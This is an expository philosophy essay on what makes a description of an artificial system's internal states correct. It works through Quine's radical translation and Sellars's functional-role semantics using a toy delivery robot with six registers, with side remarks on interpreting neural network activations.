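# Assigning meaning to the internal states of artificial systems

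## The question, and a robot to test the answers on

The internal states of an artificial system are its conditions as it works, such as the voltages in a circuit, the numbers in a computer's memory, or the lists of numbers inside a neural network. People who build and study these systems usually describe the states by what they think the states represent. For example, an engineer might call one block of memory the robot's map, and a researcher might report that a pattern of activity in a language model represents Paris. The philosophical problem is what, if anything, makes such a description correct.

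Philosophers call this aboutness *intentionality*. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland 1987) gives the example of a belief, which can be about icebergs, while an iceberg is not about anything. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano held that all mental phenomena have intentionality and no physical phenomena do, which would put minds outside the physical world. Computers made it easier to believe that physical things can have intentionality too. *Naturalising Representational Content* (Shea 2013) recounts how they supplied a model of physical items that act on one another through their form alone, yet in ways that fit what they mean. A pocket calculator, for example, changes voltages by rules that depend only on voltages, and its results are correct sums.

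Machine learning has since given the problem a practical side. Engineers use the word "representation" for any internal encoding of data that a model can use, and Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept that usage. They object to stronger claims about what large models represent of the world, because those claims need an account of what determines the content of a state, which the engineering usage never needed.

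### Three questions

Suppose a delivery robot travels round four rooms. It runs into a crate in one of them, a number in its memory changes from 0 to 1, and it avoids that room for a while. An observer knows everything about the robot's wiring, inputs and outputs. What would make the 1 mean that the room is blocked?

The wiring alone does not obviously settle this. Shea points out that a full causal description of such a system can account for every internal change and every movement without mentioning meaning. The description would also stay true if someone took the electronics out of the robot and fed them the same signals on a workbench, where there are no rooms. On Shea's view, talk of content adds an explanation of how the system deals with the things around it. Anyone who says the 1 means something is therefore either claiming a further fact or offering a convenient label, and philosophers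 disagree about which.

People often confuse three questions. One is whether the state has any content at all. The crate also left a dent in the robot's bumper, and the dent depends on the crate as much as the 1 does, but few people would call the dent a statement about the room. This question comes before the question of what the content is, since, according to *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars*, doubts about content can arise only for states that we already assume to be working as representations.

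Another question is which content the state has. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) raises it for neural networks: what makes a given state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things? The robot's 1 might mean that the room is blocked, that it contains a crate, or only that something recently pressed the bumper.

What gives an internal state its meaning is a separate question from how anyone could find out what it means. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an investigator who has every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what Karl believes, wants and means. The investigator only dramatises Lewis's question, "how do the facts determine these facts?", and Lewis sets aside how a real inquirer with limited data and patience would proceed. An experimenter may know exactly what a state does and still lack an agreed account of why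 that should amount to meaning. Even a correct account might be impossible to apply, because it might depend on facts about a machine's past that nobody recorded. The evidence is unusually good for artificial systems, though. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that researchers can know nearly everything about the algorithm an AI system is running, which nobody can do for a human brain.

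Whether a system is conscious is a separate question, which Chalmers treats as harder. A state could have content even in a system that feels nothing.

### The basic terms

The *content* of a state is what it is about, specified so that the state can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. In *Problems of representation II*, Ryder (2009) gives the example of a man who thinks that the sun is bright. The content of his thought is that the sun is bright, and his hope that the sun is bright would have the same content, as would the English sentence "The sun is bright" and its French translation.

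An *internal state* is a physical or computational condition inside a system, described without any claim about what it means. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) apply the same neutral term to brain-scan readings and to activity inside neural networks, since either may or may not represent something. "The memory cell holds a 1" describes an internal state, and "the room is blocked" is a content someone might assign to it.

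A *propositional attitude* is a stance that a system takes towards a content. Belief and desire are the standard cases, as when one person believes that it is hot outside and another wants it to be. To show why the difference matters in practice, Chalmers compares an AI system that believes that lenders often refuse loans to members of some group with a very different system that has this same content as its goal. Because "belief" and "desire" suggest a mind, Chalmers also allows a looser class of *generalised* propositional attitudes, which even a thermostat can have when it registers 60 degrees and works towards 70. With this looser class, we can ask what the robot's states mean without first deciding whether it has a mind.

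*Misrepresentation* occurs when a state's content is false of the system's situation, as when someone mistakes a cow for a horse on a dark night. *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions* gives a non-human example, the dance that honeybees use to direct other bees to nectar. The dance is correct if there is nectar at the place it indicates and incorrect if there is none. A system can misrepresent something even when it doesn't lack information. Baker and colleagues describe a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image and at first reaches to the left for an object on the right. This person's visual system carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's, but it still gets the location wrong. A theory of content has to allow for such errors, which is difficult.

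Finally, a state has *derived content* if its content comes from users or designers, and *original content* if it has the content in its own right. A shopping list has derived content, since the ink means milk only because somebody uses it that way. Dennett and Haugeland's best-known example is a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain state, and occasionally a metal slug puts it into the same state. Accepting the slug is a mistake only because of the intentions of the people who make and use the machine. If someone installs the same machine in Panama to take the quarter-balboa, a coin of the same size, weight and metal, then accepting an American quarter becomes a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

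Most people would accept this about drinks machines, but philosophers disagree about whether it is also true of human thoughts. Dennett holds that a shopping list kept in the head has the same status as one on paper. Jerry Fodor and John Searle, among others, hold that there is a deeper fact about what a person's thoughts mean.

### Activation vectors

The internal states of interest in a neural network are mostly *activation vectors*. A network processes input in stages called layers, and an activation vector is the list of numbers it computes at one layer for one piece of input. In a language model, each piece is a word or part of a word, so the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) has one vector for each layer and position in the text.

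An imaginary network has vectors of only three numbers. When it reads "the door is blocked", its first layer holds (0.8, −0.8, 0.2) at the last word. As is usual in language models, each later layer computes adjustments from the vector it receives and adds them to that vector. If the adjustments are (0.1, −0.5, 0), the second layer holds (0.9, −1.3, 0.2). When the network reads "the door is open", the second layer holds (0.9, 1.1, 0.2). These two sentences are only weak evidence that a negative second number means *blocked*. The number might equally track bad news or the spelling of the last word.

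Real vectors are far longer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) reports vectors of 4,096 numbers in Llama models, Meta's family of language models. No one chose what each number should stand for, because training set the values by improving the network's performance. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a paper on the company's language model Claude, compares these lists to activity in the human brain and calls both difficult to understand. A robot with six memory cells is a better place to begin.

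### The delivery robot

The robot drives round a loop of four rooms, numbered 1 to 4, and pauses in each so that people can load and unload it. It keeps going in the same direction unless something turns it round. It has a switch at the front that closes on touching an obstacle, and the robot then turns round. It also has a reader underneath for magnetic strips in the floor. Each room has a strip at both of its doors, with pattern *a* in room 1, *b* in room 2, *c* in room 3 and *d* in room 4. Room 1 also has a charging plate.

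The robot contains six registers, which each store one number. The engineers intended one register for each room, to track whether it is blocked, one for the robot's position and one for its battery. Naming the registers after these intended uses would assume an answer to the question of what their states mean. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott, in a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, criticized programmers who name a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and so persuade themselves that it understands. He recommended a name like "G0034", so that the programmer would have to show that the code deserved the better one. The test, as *Truly Part of You* relates it, is whether the programmer still admires the system once the suggestive names are gone. The robot's registers are therefore called U, V, W, X, Y and Z.

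| Register | What sets it | What it changes in other registers | What action follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| U (0 or 1) | Goes to 1 if the front switch closes while Y is 0; returns to 0 after ten minutes | Nothing | At 1: robot turns round when Y changes from 2 |
| V (0 or 1) | Goes to 1 if the front switch closes while Y is 1; returns to 0 after ten minutes | Nothing | At 1: robot turns round when Y changes from 3 |
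| W (0 or 1) | Goes to 1 if the front switch closes while Y is 2; returns to 0 after ten minutes | Nothing | At 1: robot turns round when Y changes from 0 |
| X (0 or 1) | Goes to 1 if the front switch closes while Y is 3; returns to 0 after ten minutes | Nothing | At 1: robot turns round when Y changes from 1 |
| Y (0, 1, 2 or 3) | Strip *a* sets it to 0, *b* to 1, *c* to 2, *d* to 3 | Selects which of U, V, W and X the front switch can set | None alone; its changes time the turns and the stop for charging |
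| Z (0 or 1) | Goes to 1 when the battery falls below 11 volts; returns to 0 above 12.5 volts | On going to 1, sets U to 0 | At 1: robot stops on the charging plate when Y next becomes 0, and stays until Z is 0 |

The format is close to a *machine table*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes as a set of instructions that each specify which state the machine enters and what output it produces, given its current state and input.

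Suppose a crate stands in room 2. The robot arrives from room 1, crosses the strip, and Y changes from 0 to 1. When it touches the crate, the switch closes, V changes to 1 and the robot turns round. It drives back through rooms 1 and 4 into room 3, where Y changes from 3 to 2. V is still 1, so the robot turns round again. It shuttles between rooms 3, 4 and 1 until ten minutes have passed and V returns to 0, and then it enters room 2 again.

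The engineers' reading of V, that V at 1 means room 2 is blocked, fits this well. But if a porter takes the crate away after two minutes, V is false on this reading for the next eight. V at 1 could instead mean that the switch closed within the last ten minutes while Y was 1. On that reading V is still true after the crate is gone, and it could hardly ever be false unless the electronics failed. The robot behaves the same way on either reading, so whether it has made an error depends on which content V has. V could also be read as an order to turn back when leaving room 4, which the robot could carry out or fail to carry out, but which would be neither true nor false.

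Register U is harder for the engineers to interpret. When the battery runs low, Z sets U to 0 whether or not anything has moved in room 1, because the robot has to try to reach its charging plate. If U at 0 means that room 1 is clear, then a low battery makes the robot believe this without evidence. Perhaps U at 0 means only that room 1 is worth trying. The engineers can't tell from the table which reading is right, even though the table is complete.

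### The main answers

The American philosopher W. V. Quine approached meaning through translation. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, he held that no single translation is uniquely correct, so V would mean that room 2 is blocked only relative to some manual pairing the robot's states with our sentences. Wilfrid Sellars, and later Paul and Patricia Churchland, looked to V's functional role: what typically causes V, what other states it leads to and what actions it produces. For Donald Davidson, Lewis and Dennett, V has the content assigned by the interpretation that makes the best sense of the robot as acting on beliefs and desires. Causal theories, such as those of Fred Dretske and Fodor, base V's content on its dependence on blocked rooms, and teleological theories, such as Ruth Millikan's, base it on the job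 that selection, learning or design has given V. Another view is that V means only what people take it to mean. In one version, which Egan develops in *How to Think about Mental Content* and which *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* opposes, talk of rooms and crates is a gloss that theorists add to the computation.

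## Quine: content as what a translation manual assigns

Quine asked how much a translator could learn about a language with no dictionary, bilingual speaker or shared history to rely on. He called this task *radical translation*. Its aim is a translation manual that pairs every sentence of the foreign language with a sentence of our own. Translators of Frisian can use its resemblance to English, and translators of Hungarian can use traditional equivalents that developed through a shared culture. The linguist in Quine's 1960 book can observe only what reaches the speakers' senses and what they do in response.

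### From one sentence to a dictionary

The linguist starts with remarks about conspicuous events. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess, treating both as complete one-word sentences. Listening alone is a poor test of this guess. If the language has sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit", a speaker who sees a white rabbit will usually volunteer only one of them, so the linguist can't tell how their uses overlap. The linguist therefore has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note whether the speaker agrees.

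The linguist needs to recognise the speakers' words for yes and no. Suppose the speakers keep answering "Evet" or "Yok". The linguist can repeat the speakers' own remarks back to them, and if they mostly answer "Evet", it probably means yes. Quine later admitted, in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (1970), that even this step depends slightly on a decision about what to count as agreement.

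Quine could then define the *stimulus meaning* of a sentence. A stimulation is whatever reaches the speaker's eyes and other senses over a short period, up to some chosen limit. He used stimulations instead of rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would get the same answer as a real one. For a sentence S and a speaker at a given time, the definition runs:

- A stimulation σ belongs to the *affirmative* stimulus meaning of S if and only if there is some stimulation σ′ such that the speaker would dissent from S after σ′ and would then assent to S after σ.
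- The *negative* stimulus meaning is the same with assent and dissent exchanged.
- The stimulus meaning of S is the ordered pair of these two sets.

The change of answer matters because it shows that σ prompted the assent. If someone is away tracking a giraffe, speakers will assent all day to a sentence that reports it, whatever they are looking at. Some stimulations belong to neither set, such as a glimpse too poor for the speaker to judge.

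"Red" and "Rabbit" each have much the same stimulus meaning for all English speakers, and Quine called such sentences *observation sentences*. "Bachelor" is not one of them, because the sight of a man's face prompts assent only from people who already know he is unmarried. Even "Gavagai" may not match "Rabbit" exactly. Local people might recognise a half-seen rabbit by a kind of fly that is found near rabbits and that the linguist may never have heard of. Quine saw no way to decide whether the fly belongs to the meaning of "Gavagai" or is just something that speakers know about rabbits, so the linguist settles for a close match.

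A translator can also use assent and dissent to identify some logical words. An expression means "not" if adding it to any short sentence turns assent into dissent and dissent into assent. Another means "and" if speakers assent to a compound formed with it exactly when they would assent to both parts. Under these tests, a translator could never discover a people who sincerely believe contradictions, because a manual is wrong if it translates a sentence that speakers assent to as "p and not p".

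The linguist can find sentences that speakers accept after every stimulation, and pairs of sentences that always get the same verdict from the same speaker, such as "Bachelor" and "Unmarried man". This leaves most of the language untranslated, so the linguist cuts utterances into short recurring pieces and pairs these with English words and constructions. Quine called the pairings *analytical hypotheses*. They have to agree with the translations already established, and they generate an English sentence for each of the infinitely many foreign sentences. For most of those sentences, the analytical hypotheses are the translation's only support.

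### What "gavagai" shows

The evidence for translating the sentence "Gavagai" as "Rabbit" does not show that the word *gavagai* applies to rabbits. It might apply to brief stages of a rabbit's life, to undetached parts of rabbits, to the single scattered object made up of all rabbits, or to rabbithood. A person pointing at one of these is also pointing at the others.

The linguist can't settle whether gavagais are rabbits or rabbit stages by pointing twice and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that. The question contains a foreign expression that the linguist can translate as "is the same as" only by an analytical hypothesis. Suppose the speaker says yes when the linguist points twice at one rabbit. The answer shows that gavagais are rabbits if the expression means "is the same as", but that they are rabbit stages if it means "is a stage of the same animal as". Quine expected that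 a translator could always keep the fit with what speakers say by making further adjustments of this kind elsewhere in the manual.

Many readers took the rabbit example to be Quine's main argument, and some proposed using screens and similar devices to show speakers what the linguist was asking about. Quine replied that the example shows only the *inscrutability of terms*, meaning that the evidence does not fix what a word refers to. As a sentence, "Gavagai" has only one translation, apart from others with the same stimulus meaning. The *indeterminacy of translation* is the thesis that rival manuals can fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still give incompatible translations of countless whole sentences. On this view there is, in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "no fact of the matter" about which translation is correct.

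### The argument from physics

Quine addresses his strongest argument for this to people who already accept that observation *underdetermines* physical theory. He thought that two physical theories, A and B, could contradict each other and still both fit all the truths about observable events at every place and time, including events that nobody ever observes.

Suppose the linguist meets a foreign physicist. The linguist can match the physicist's observation sentences with ours by their stimulus meanings. To translate the theoretical sentences, the linguist needs analytical hypotheses, and the main test of these is whether the translated theory implies the same observations as the physicist's. But A and B imply the same observations, so the linguist may be able to translate the physicist as believing either one.

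One of the translations might be much simpler, giving the linguist a practical reason to prefer it. Both might be so cumbersome that the linguist credits the physicist with some other theory, or with none. But if A and B work about equally well, new experiments will not settle the choice, because both theories predict the same results. Asking the physicist will not settle it either, because the linguist has to translate the answers. Quine concluded that the linguist would then choose whichever translation they happened to think of first.

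This goes beyond the underdetermination of physics. Even after we adopt A as our own theory, we can still translate the physicist as believing either A or its rival. According to *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, when two incompatible accounts fit all possible evidence, the choice between them is merely underdetermined if some fact makes one true and the other false, and indeterminate if no such fact exists. Quine took all facts to be physical facts. Rival theories in physics make incompatible claims about those facts, but rival translation manuals can both be compatible with all of them.

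Quine acknowledged that his argument applies only where observation leaves room for choice between theories. Someone who thinks this happens only in the most speculative physics has to accept indeterminacy only in translating that physics. Quine himself thought it also happens in talk about ordinary objects.

Quine attacked the idea that a sentence and its correct translation express the same thought, which the translator has to identify. Someone relies on this idea if they reply that the physicist knows which theory he believes, even if we can't find out. *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* quotes Quine's description of the whole thought experiment as a critique of "the uncritical notion of meanings". People learn a language from what others observably say and do, and Kemp (2022), in *Observation Sentences Revisited*, quotes him as holding that linguistic meaning contains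 nothing more than this. A perfectly bilingual speaker would not remove the indeterminacy, because their way of pairing the two languages is private, and another bilingual could pair them differently while speaking each language in the same way. For Quine, then, we can ask what a sentence means in our language only relative to a translation manual.

### Translating the delivery robot

The delivery robot doesn't speak, so the translator needs a substitute for assent and dissent. A natural choice is to treat each register as a sentence. A stimulation is a sequence of signals from the front switch, the strip reader and the battery. A stimulation that switches the register to 1 counts as assent, and one that switches it to 0 counts as dissent. Register Y has four values, so the translator can treat it as four sentences, such as "Y is at 1". The translator doesn't have to ask anything, because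 each register always has a value.

| State | What prompts assent | What prompts dissent | English sentence with the closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y at 1 | Reading strip *b* | Reading strip *a*, *c* or *d* | "The last strip was *b*" |
| Z at 1 | The battery falling below 11 volts | The battery rising above 12.5 volts | "The battery is low" |
| V at 1 | The switch closing, if the last strip was *b* | Nothing that lasts less than ten minutes | "The switch closed within the last ten minutes, just after strip *b*" |
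| U at 1 | The switch closing, if the last strip was *a* | The battery falling below 11 volts; otherwise nothing that lasts less than ten minutes | "The switch closed within the last ten minutes, just after strip *a*, and the battery has not run low since" |

A brief stimulation is enough to determine how Y and Z respond. When the battery is between 11 and 12.5 volts, Z doesn't change, much as a speaker who gets only a poor glimpse gives no verdict. V is more like "Bachelor", since a bump on the front switch turns it on only if the robot has recently read strip *b*. Quine noticed that sentences like this become more observational if we allow longer stimulations. The same is true of V, which always responds the same way to a stimulation long enough to include both the strip and the bump. W and X work like V.

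The sentence about the switch matches V more closely than the engineers' translation, "Room 2 is blocked". The sight of an empty room makes us dissent from the engineers' sentence, but V would stay at 1 if a porter carried the robot through an empty room 2. Matching therefore favours the reading on which V is almost never wrong. This is a general feature of Quine's method. He pointed out that a linguist who only matches observation sentences has no reason to call any of the speakers' verdicts false, except to keep the manual simple. To say that the robot misrepresents room 2 after the crate has gone, the translator has to accept a worse match to get a simpler manual that translates each of U, V, W and X as the claim that a particular room is blocked. For U, the translator would also have to dismiss the effect of the low battery as interference.

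By Quine's test, nothing in this robot counts as a logical word. A register that was at 1 exactly when V was at 0 would count as "not V", but none of the six registers is related to another in this way.

Splitting V into words requires analytical hypotheses. A translator might split it into a name for room 2 and a word for "blocked", on the grounds that the robot has four registers of the same design, one for each room. But V could just as well be about a ten-minute stage of room 2, or the stretch of floor between two strips. Quine's linguist could at least ask about sameness once the manual had a translation for "same". The robot has no register that functions as "same" or as a plural, so a translator has even less reason to choose between rooms and stages of rooms. The argument from physics barely applies here, because the robot has no theoretical sentences. It would matter much more for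 a language model whose internal states concerned electrons or the causes of inflation.

The robot also has no eyes, which makes a problem in Quine's theory more acute. Translation was supposed to match stimulations, which he came to define by the firing of a person's sensory receptors. But, as Kemp explains, no two people have the same arrangement of receptors. Quine eventually answered that natural selection has given people inherited standards of similarity that fit their surroundings and therefore fit each other. This answer doesn't cover a robot and its translator, because they share no ancestors. If strip *b* lines up with our idea of room 2, it does so because engineers put the strips there, and anyone who relies on that knowledge of the design is no longer doing radical translation. Davidson proposed matching sentences by the external objects that prompt them instead. Quine rejected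 this because it assumes that people talk about the same objects, which he wanted to explain.

### Opening the machine

A strict follower of Quine would object that registers are not overt behaviour. An outside observer would see only that the robot stops, turns round and drives on, and a translator must look inside the machine to read V.

Quine kept his linguist outside the speaker's head because he was studying a language that a community shares, and different people's nervous systems can produce the same speech in different ways. He also denied that brain science would uncover the missing facts. He was willing to expect a distinct physical mechanism for every genuinely distinct mental state, but saw no reason to expect one for every distinction we can draw in everyday talk about beliefs. He doubted that it means anything to ask whether the physicist really believes A or B.

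Critics have called this restriction arbitrary. Yoes sets out the complaint that Quine did much to discredit the demand that every scientific term reduce to observations, but then imposed a similar demand on the study of meaning. A linguist could instead treat "meaning" as a theoretical term and judge it by how well the whole theory works. On this view, the indeterminacy of translation is hardly surprising if we admit only behaviour as evidence. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* mentions two kinds of physical fact that might settle what a word picks out: facts about the speaker's brain and about the causal links between uses of the word and things in the world.

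The reply is stronger for machines than for people. The robot did not learn its registers from a community, so the translator has no shared usage to protect from individual quirks. The wiring also rules out some manuals. The engineers could have built a robot that moves the same way but keeps a single list of recent collisions. Nobody could tell the two designs apart from outside, but anyone who opened them would see that only one has a separate state for each room.

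It does not rule out every rival translation, though, since even the complete table of registers left both readings of V open. The difficulty therefore can't come only from restricting the evidence to behaviour. It is still disputed whether some other physical fact, perhaps about the robot's history or its links to the rooms, makes one of these translations correct.

### Dolan's objection

Dolan (1967), an early critic of Quine's theory, wrote *A Note on Quine's Theory of Radical Translation* for people who were trying to program computers to translate. He thought that they did not yet have a clear idea of what translation was. He restated Quine's requirements one by one to see whether they could be used to tell a good manual from a bad one.

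Quine allowed that a linguist who became bilingual could translate sentences like "Bachelor" by noticing which sentences of the two languages he gives the same verdicts in the same situations. Dolan argued that this works as a general test only if every such foreign sentence has an English sentence that matches it for all bilinguals. But people can become bilingual without guidance from other bilinguals, and the rest of Quine's evidence is too thin to lead them all to the same pairings. If they do agree, Dolan concluded, they are probably responding to evidence that Quine left out. And if Quine surveyed only part of the evidence, he did not show that translation is indeterminate given all of it.

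Dolan considered whether people agree because they are born with similar ways of sorting the world. He thought this implausible, and also a threat to Quine's position, since an inborn tendency to think of rabbits instead of rabbit stages would remove the choice that Quine needed. But Quine's later appeal to natural selection suggests a reply. Inherited standards of similarity could lead people to agree about when to say "Gavagai" without settling whether the word applies to rabbits or to rabbit stages, because the two look the same. This explanation works less well for "Bachelor", since people's judgments about who is a bachelor depend on what they have heard. Dolan also assumed that bilinguals agree, without trying to establish it. His assumption covers only sentences whose truth people judge on each occasion, but Quine's argument from physics concerns theoretical sentences.

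Dolan also points out that all of Quine's tests start from sentences, but Quine gave no behavioural test for what counts as a sentence. The same problem arises for machines. Choosing what to translate looks easy for the robot because it has only six registers. In a neural network, before matching anything, the translator has to decide whether to translate single numbers, whole activation vectors or patterns spread over several layers.

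### Engineers and field linguists

Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, compares engineers who study neural networks with Quine's linguist. His main example is an image classifier that learned from photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, and then labeled snowy landscapes as wolves. In his view, the word "wolf" designates snow for this system. He thinks engineers face the inscrutability of reference when they try to find out what the system designates, and that the same problem arose in training, when the system had to learn what people meant by "wolf". He also says nobody can know what the number 0.42 means at neuron 456. He concludes that engineers should hope for partial interpretations and give up on complete explanations.

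An engineer who sees the label "wolf" appear starts in much the same position as a linguist who hears "Gavagai" for the first time, and may too quickly assume that the system sorts the world as people do. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use the same two examples to argue that an AI system's fluent use of a word is not enough to show that it shares our concept.

But the wolf example illustrates a much easier problem than Quine's. Wolves and snow often occur separately, so an engineer can show the classifier a wolf on grass, or snow without a wolf, and see which one gets the label. Demichelis describes a tool called LIME, which estimates how much different parts of a picture contributed to the classifier's answer. More evidence settles the matter here, as it does at the early stage when Quine's linguist asks further questions to find out whether "Gavagai" means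 "White", "Animal" or "Rabbit".

It is also unclear whether the number at neuron 456 should have a meaning of its own. Quine observed that we can translate "for the sake of" into a language that has no equivalents for some of the phrase's words. Likewise, a single number may have no translation even though the larger pattern it belongs to has one. The engineer can also change the number and see how the output changes, which no field linguist could do with a speaker's neurons.

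Such tests cannot settle Quine's own problem. Any photograph of a wolf also shows a stage in the life of a wolf and some undetached parts of one. Even if a classifier labelled every picture correctly, all three translations of its label "wolf" would still fit, and the engineer would probably write down the ordinary English word without noticing the alternatives.

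## Sellars and the Churchlands: content as functional role

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89) agreed with Quine that to say what a foreign word means is to translate it into our own language, but disagreed about what makes the translation correct. Quine relied mainly on what prompts speakers to accept a sentence. Sellars also counted what they infer from it and what they do as a result, and he thought a translation was correct if the two expressions played the same role in their languages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, he was the first to give an explicitly functionalist treatment of intentional states, in which a state's content depends on its role and not on what it is made of.

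### What "means" does

English speakers learn from "'Und' means and" that Germans use "und" the way we use "and". The sentence is true and useful even though there is no object for "und" to be connected with. Sellars treated every statement of this form in the same way. He thought "'Rot' means red" explains how Germans use "rot", and that it is a mistake, though a natural one, to hear it as connecting the word with something outside language, such as the colour red.

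He invented a notation called *dot quotation* to make the point explicit. Ordinary quotation marks pick out a word by its spelling. Dots around an English word turn it into a common noun for anything, in any language, that plays the role the word plays in English. The English word "red" is then a •red•, and so is the German word "rot". On the analysis in Sellars's *Meaning as functional classification* (1974), "'Rot' means red" comes out as:

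"Rot"s (in German) are •red•s.

This has the same form as "Ravens are birds". It puts a word into a class, and "means" is only a special way of writing "are".

Sellars often compared words with chess pieces. He imagined Texans playing chess with makes of car as pieces and counties as squares. A car that moves and captures as a pawn does would be a pawn in that game, rather than stand for a pawn somewhere else. We could explain the car's role to a chess player in a few words, because the player already knows what pawns do. In the same way, "'Rot' means red" helps only people who can already use "red".

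Some statements about meaning seem to mention abstract objects, such as "'Rot' stands for redness". Sellars read "redness" here as "the •red•", a phrase that works like "the lion" in "The lion is tawny". That sentence is about lions in general, and "'Rot' stands for redness" likewise says that "rot"s are •red•s. If he was right, an investigator who wants to know what a register in a robot means only has to compare its role with the roles of our own words, and doesn't have to explain how the register could be connected to a property or a proposition.

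### Three kinds of move

Sellars described these roles in "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954) and returned to them in the 1974 paper. A driver who stops at a traffic light makes all three of the moves that he distinguished:

- In a *language-entry transition*, the driver responds to the light by saying or thinking "The light is red".
- In an *intra-linguistic move*, the driver goes from one sentence to another, such as from "The light is red" to "I shall stop now".
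- In a *language-departure transition*, the driver responds to "I shall stop now" by pressing the brake.

The first step is not an inference, because it starts from a traffic light and not from a premise. Sellars used "shall" to express intentions, which he thought were where departures usually start. His moves within language also included many steps that logic alone does not justify. The step from "It is raining" to "The streets will be wet" depends on what rain is, and he thought that a person who never made such steps would not mean *rain* by "rain".

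A word's role consists of the moves that are correct for it, which raises a problem about learning. If children learned to speak by obeying rules, they would first have to understand the rules, which would already require a language. Sellars's solution was that behaviour can follow a pattern, and occur because of the pattern, without anyone having the pattern in mind. In one of his examples, each step of a honeybee's dance happens because it belongs to a dance that helped earlier bees to survive, but no bee plans the dance. Children also start out without the rules in mind, and adults who know the rules encourage and correct them until their speech follows the rules.

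Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars never clearly explains what these moves and transitions are. People infer thousands of things from "This is red", and it is hard to say which of those inferences belong to the role of "red". The delivery robot is an easier case because its table lists every transition.

### From speech to thought

So far this theory covers only words, and the robot has none. Sellars extended it to thoughts in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956) with an invented story about early humans. DeVries (2022), in *Science, Perception, and Reality by Wilfrid Sellars*, calls them a community of proto-persons. They can talk about public objects and about what their words mean, but they have no idea that anyone has thoughts. They are puzzled that people often act intelligently while saying nothing.

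A genius named Jones then proposes a theory that people have inner episodes that resemble speech, and that these episodes lead to spoken sentences when people think out loud. On this theory, a woman who looks at the sky and silently picks up her umbrella has had an inner episode that plays the role of the sentence "It is going to rain". Jones teaches the others to apply the theory to their neighbours, based on the neighbours' behaviour. Later he trains them to report their own thoughts, which they learn to do without first observing their own behaviour.

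In this story, thoughts have content in the same way that sentences do. An inner episode is about rain because it is an •It is going to rain•. Jones's theory does not specify what the episodes are made of, so they could turn out to be events in the brain. Talk about thoughts is also theoretical from the start, and Jones's neighbours accept it because it explains behaviour. Nothing in the story rules out, in principle, a machine having thoughts.

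Sellars was slow to move from thoughts to the workings of brains. Akagi (2009) notes in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity* that Sellars's functionalism was first of all about meaning, and that he considered extending it to cognition only late in his career.

### A manual for the delivery robot, by role

To translate the robot in this way, the translator picks, for each register, the English sentence with the most similar role.

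The best match by stimulation for Y at 1 was "The last strip was *b*". But a person who bumped into a crate and knew only that the last strip was *b* could not work out which room to avoid. From "I am in room 2" and "Something is in my way", the person could infer that something is in the way in room 2. In the robot, Y at 1 and a closing switch together set V, which keeps the robot out of room 2, so Y at 1 works more like "I am in room 2".

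This changes what counts as an error. If a porter carries the robot from room 2 to room 4 without passing it over a strip, Y stays at 1. "The last strip was *b*" is still true, but "I am in room 2" is false, and the robot will act as if it were in room 2. If it then hits something in room 4, it will set V and start avoiding room 2.

Stimulation favoured translating V as a sentence about the switch having closed within the last ten minutes. Role counts against that translation too, because in English a remark about a switch does not by itself give anyone a reason to turn round. "Room 2 is blocked" does give a reason, at least to someone who wants to keep making deliveries, but "I shall keep out of room 2" fits just as well. People normally move from the first of these sentences to the second, whereas the robot has a single register linking the bump directly to the turn, so V's role covers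 parts of the roles of both sentences.

A low battery resets register U, which gives the translator a way to choose. A low battery is a bad reason to stop believing that room 1 is blocked, but a good reason to give up an intention to keep out of room 1, where the charger is. The four registers have the same design, so the translator has some reason to treat V, W and X as intentions as well.

| State | Closest match by stimulation | Closest match by role | Transition that makes the difference |
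|---|---|---|---|
| Y at 1 | "The last strip was *b*" | "I am in room 2" | With a bump, it sets the register that keeps the robot out of room 2 |
| Z at 1 | "The battery is low" | "The battery is low, so I shall recharge in room 1" | It stops the robot on the charging plate until the battery is well above 11 volts |
| V at 1 | "The switch closed within the last ten minutes, just after strip *b*" | "I shall keep out of room 2", or less clearly "Room 2 is blocked" | It turns the robot round before room 2 |
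| U at 1 | As for V, with strip *a*, and "the battery has not run low since" | "I shall keep out of room 1" | A low battery cancels it |

If V is an intention, it does not become false when the porter removes the crate. The robot is just sticking to a plan it no longer has a good reason for. The engineers could make "Room 2 is blocked" a better translation by giving V a second use, such as making the robot radio a porter to clear room 2 when V is 1. The belief that the room is blocked would then explain both the call and the turn, while the intention to stay away would explain only the turn.

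A translator who compares roles can therefore rule out some manuals that fit the stimulations. But the translator still can't choose between room 2 and the stretch of floor between its strips, because every transition makes as much sense either way.

### Sellars's robot

Sellars described a robot in "Being and Being Known" (1960), in a passage that Sachs (2022) quotes at length in *A cybernetic theory of persons*. The robot sends out high-frequency radiation, and the reflections carry the structure of its surroundings and its own body. It wanders around and records on a tape what it detects. It adds records by deduction and by generalising from earlier ones, and it decides what to do by applying built-in resolutions to its circumstances. As it does this, it copes better and better with its environment. Sellars remarks that in human terms we would say it was learning more and more facts, but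 he puts words like "observations" and "inferences" in quotation marks.

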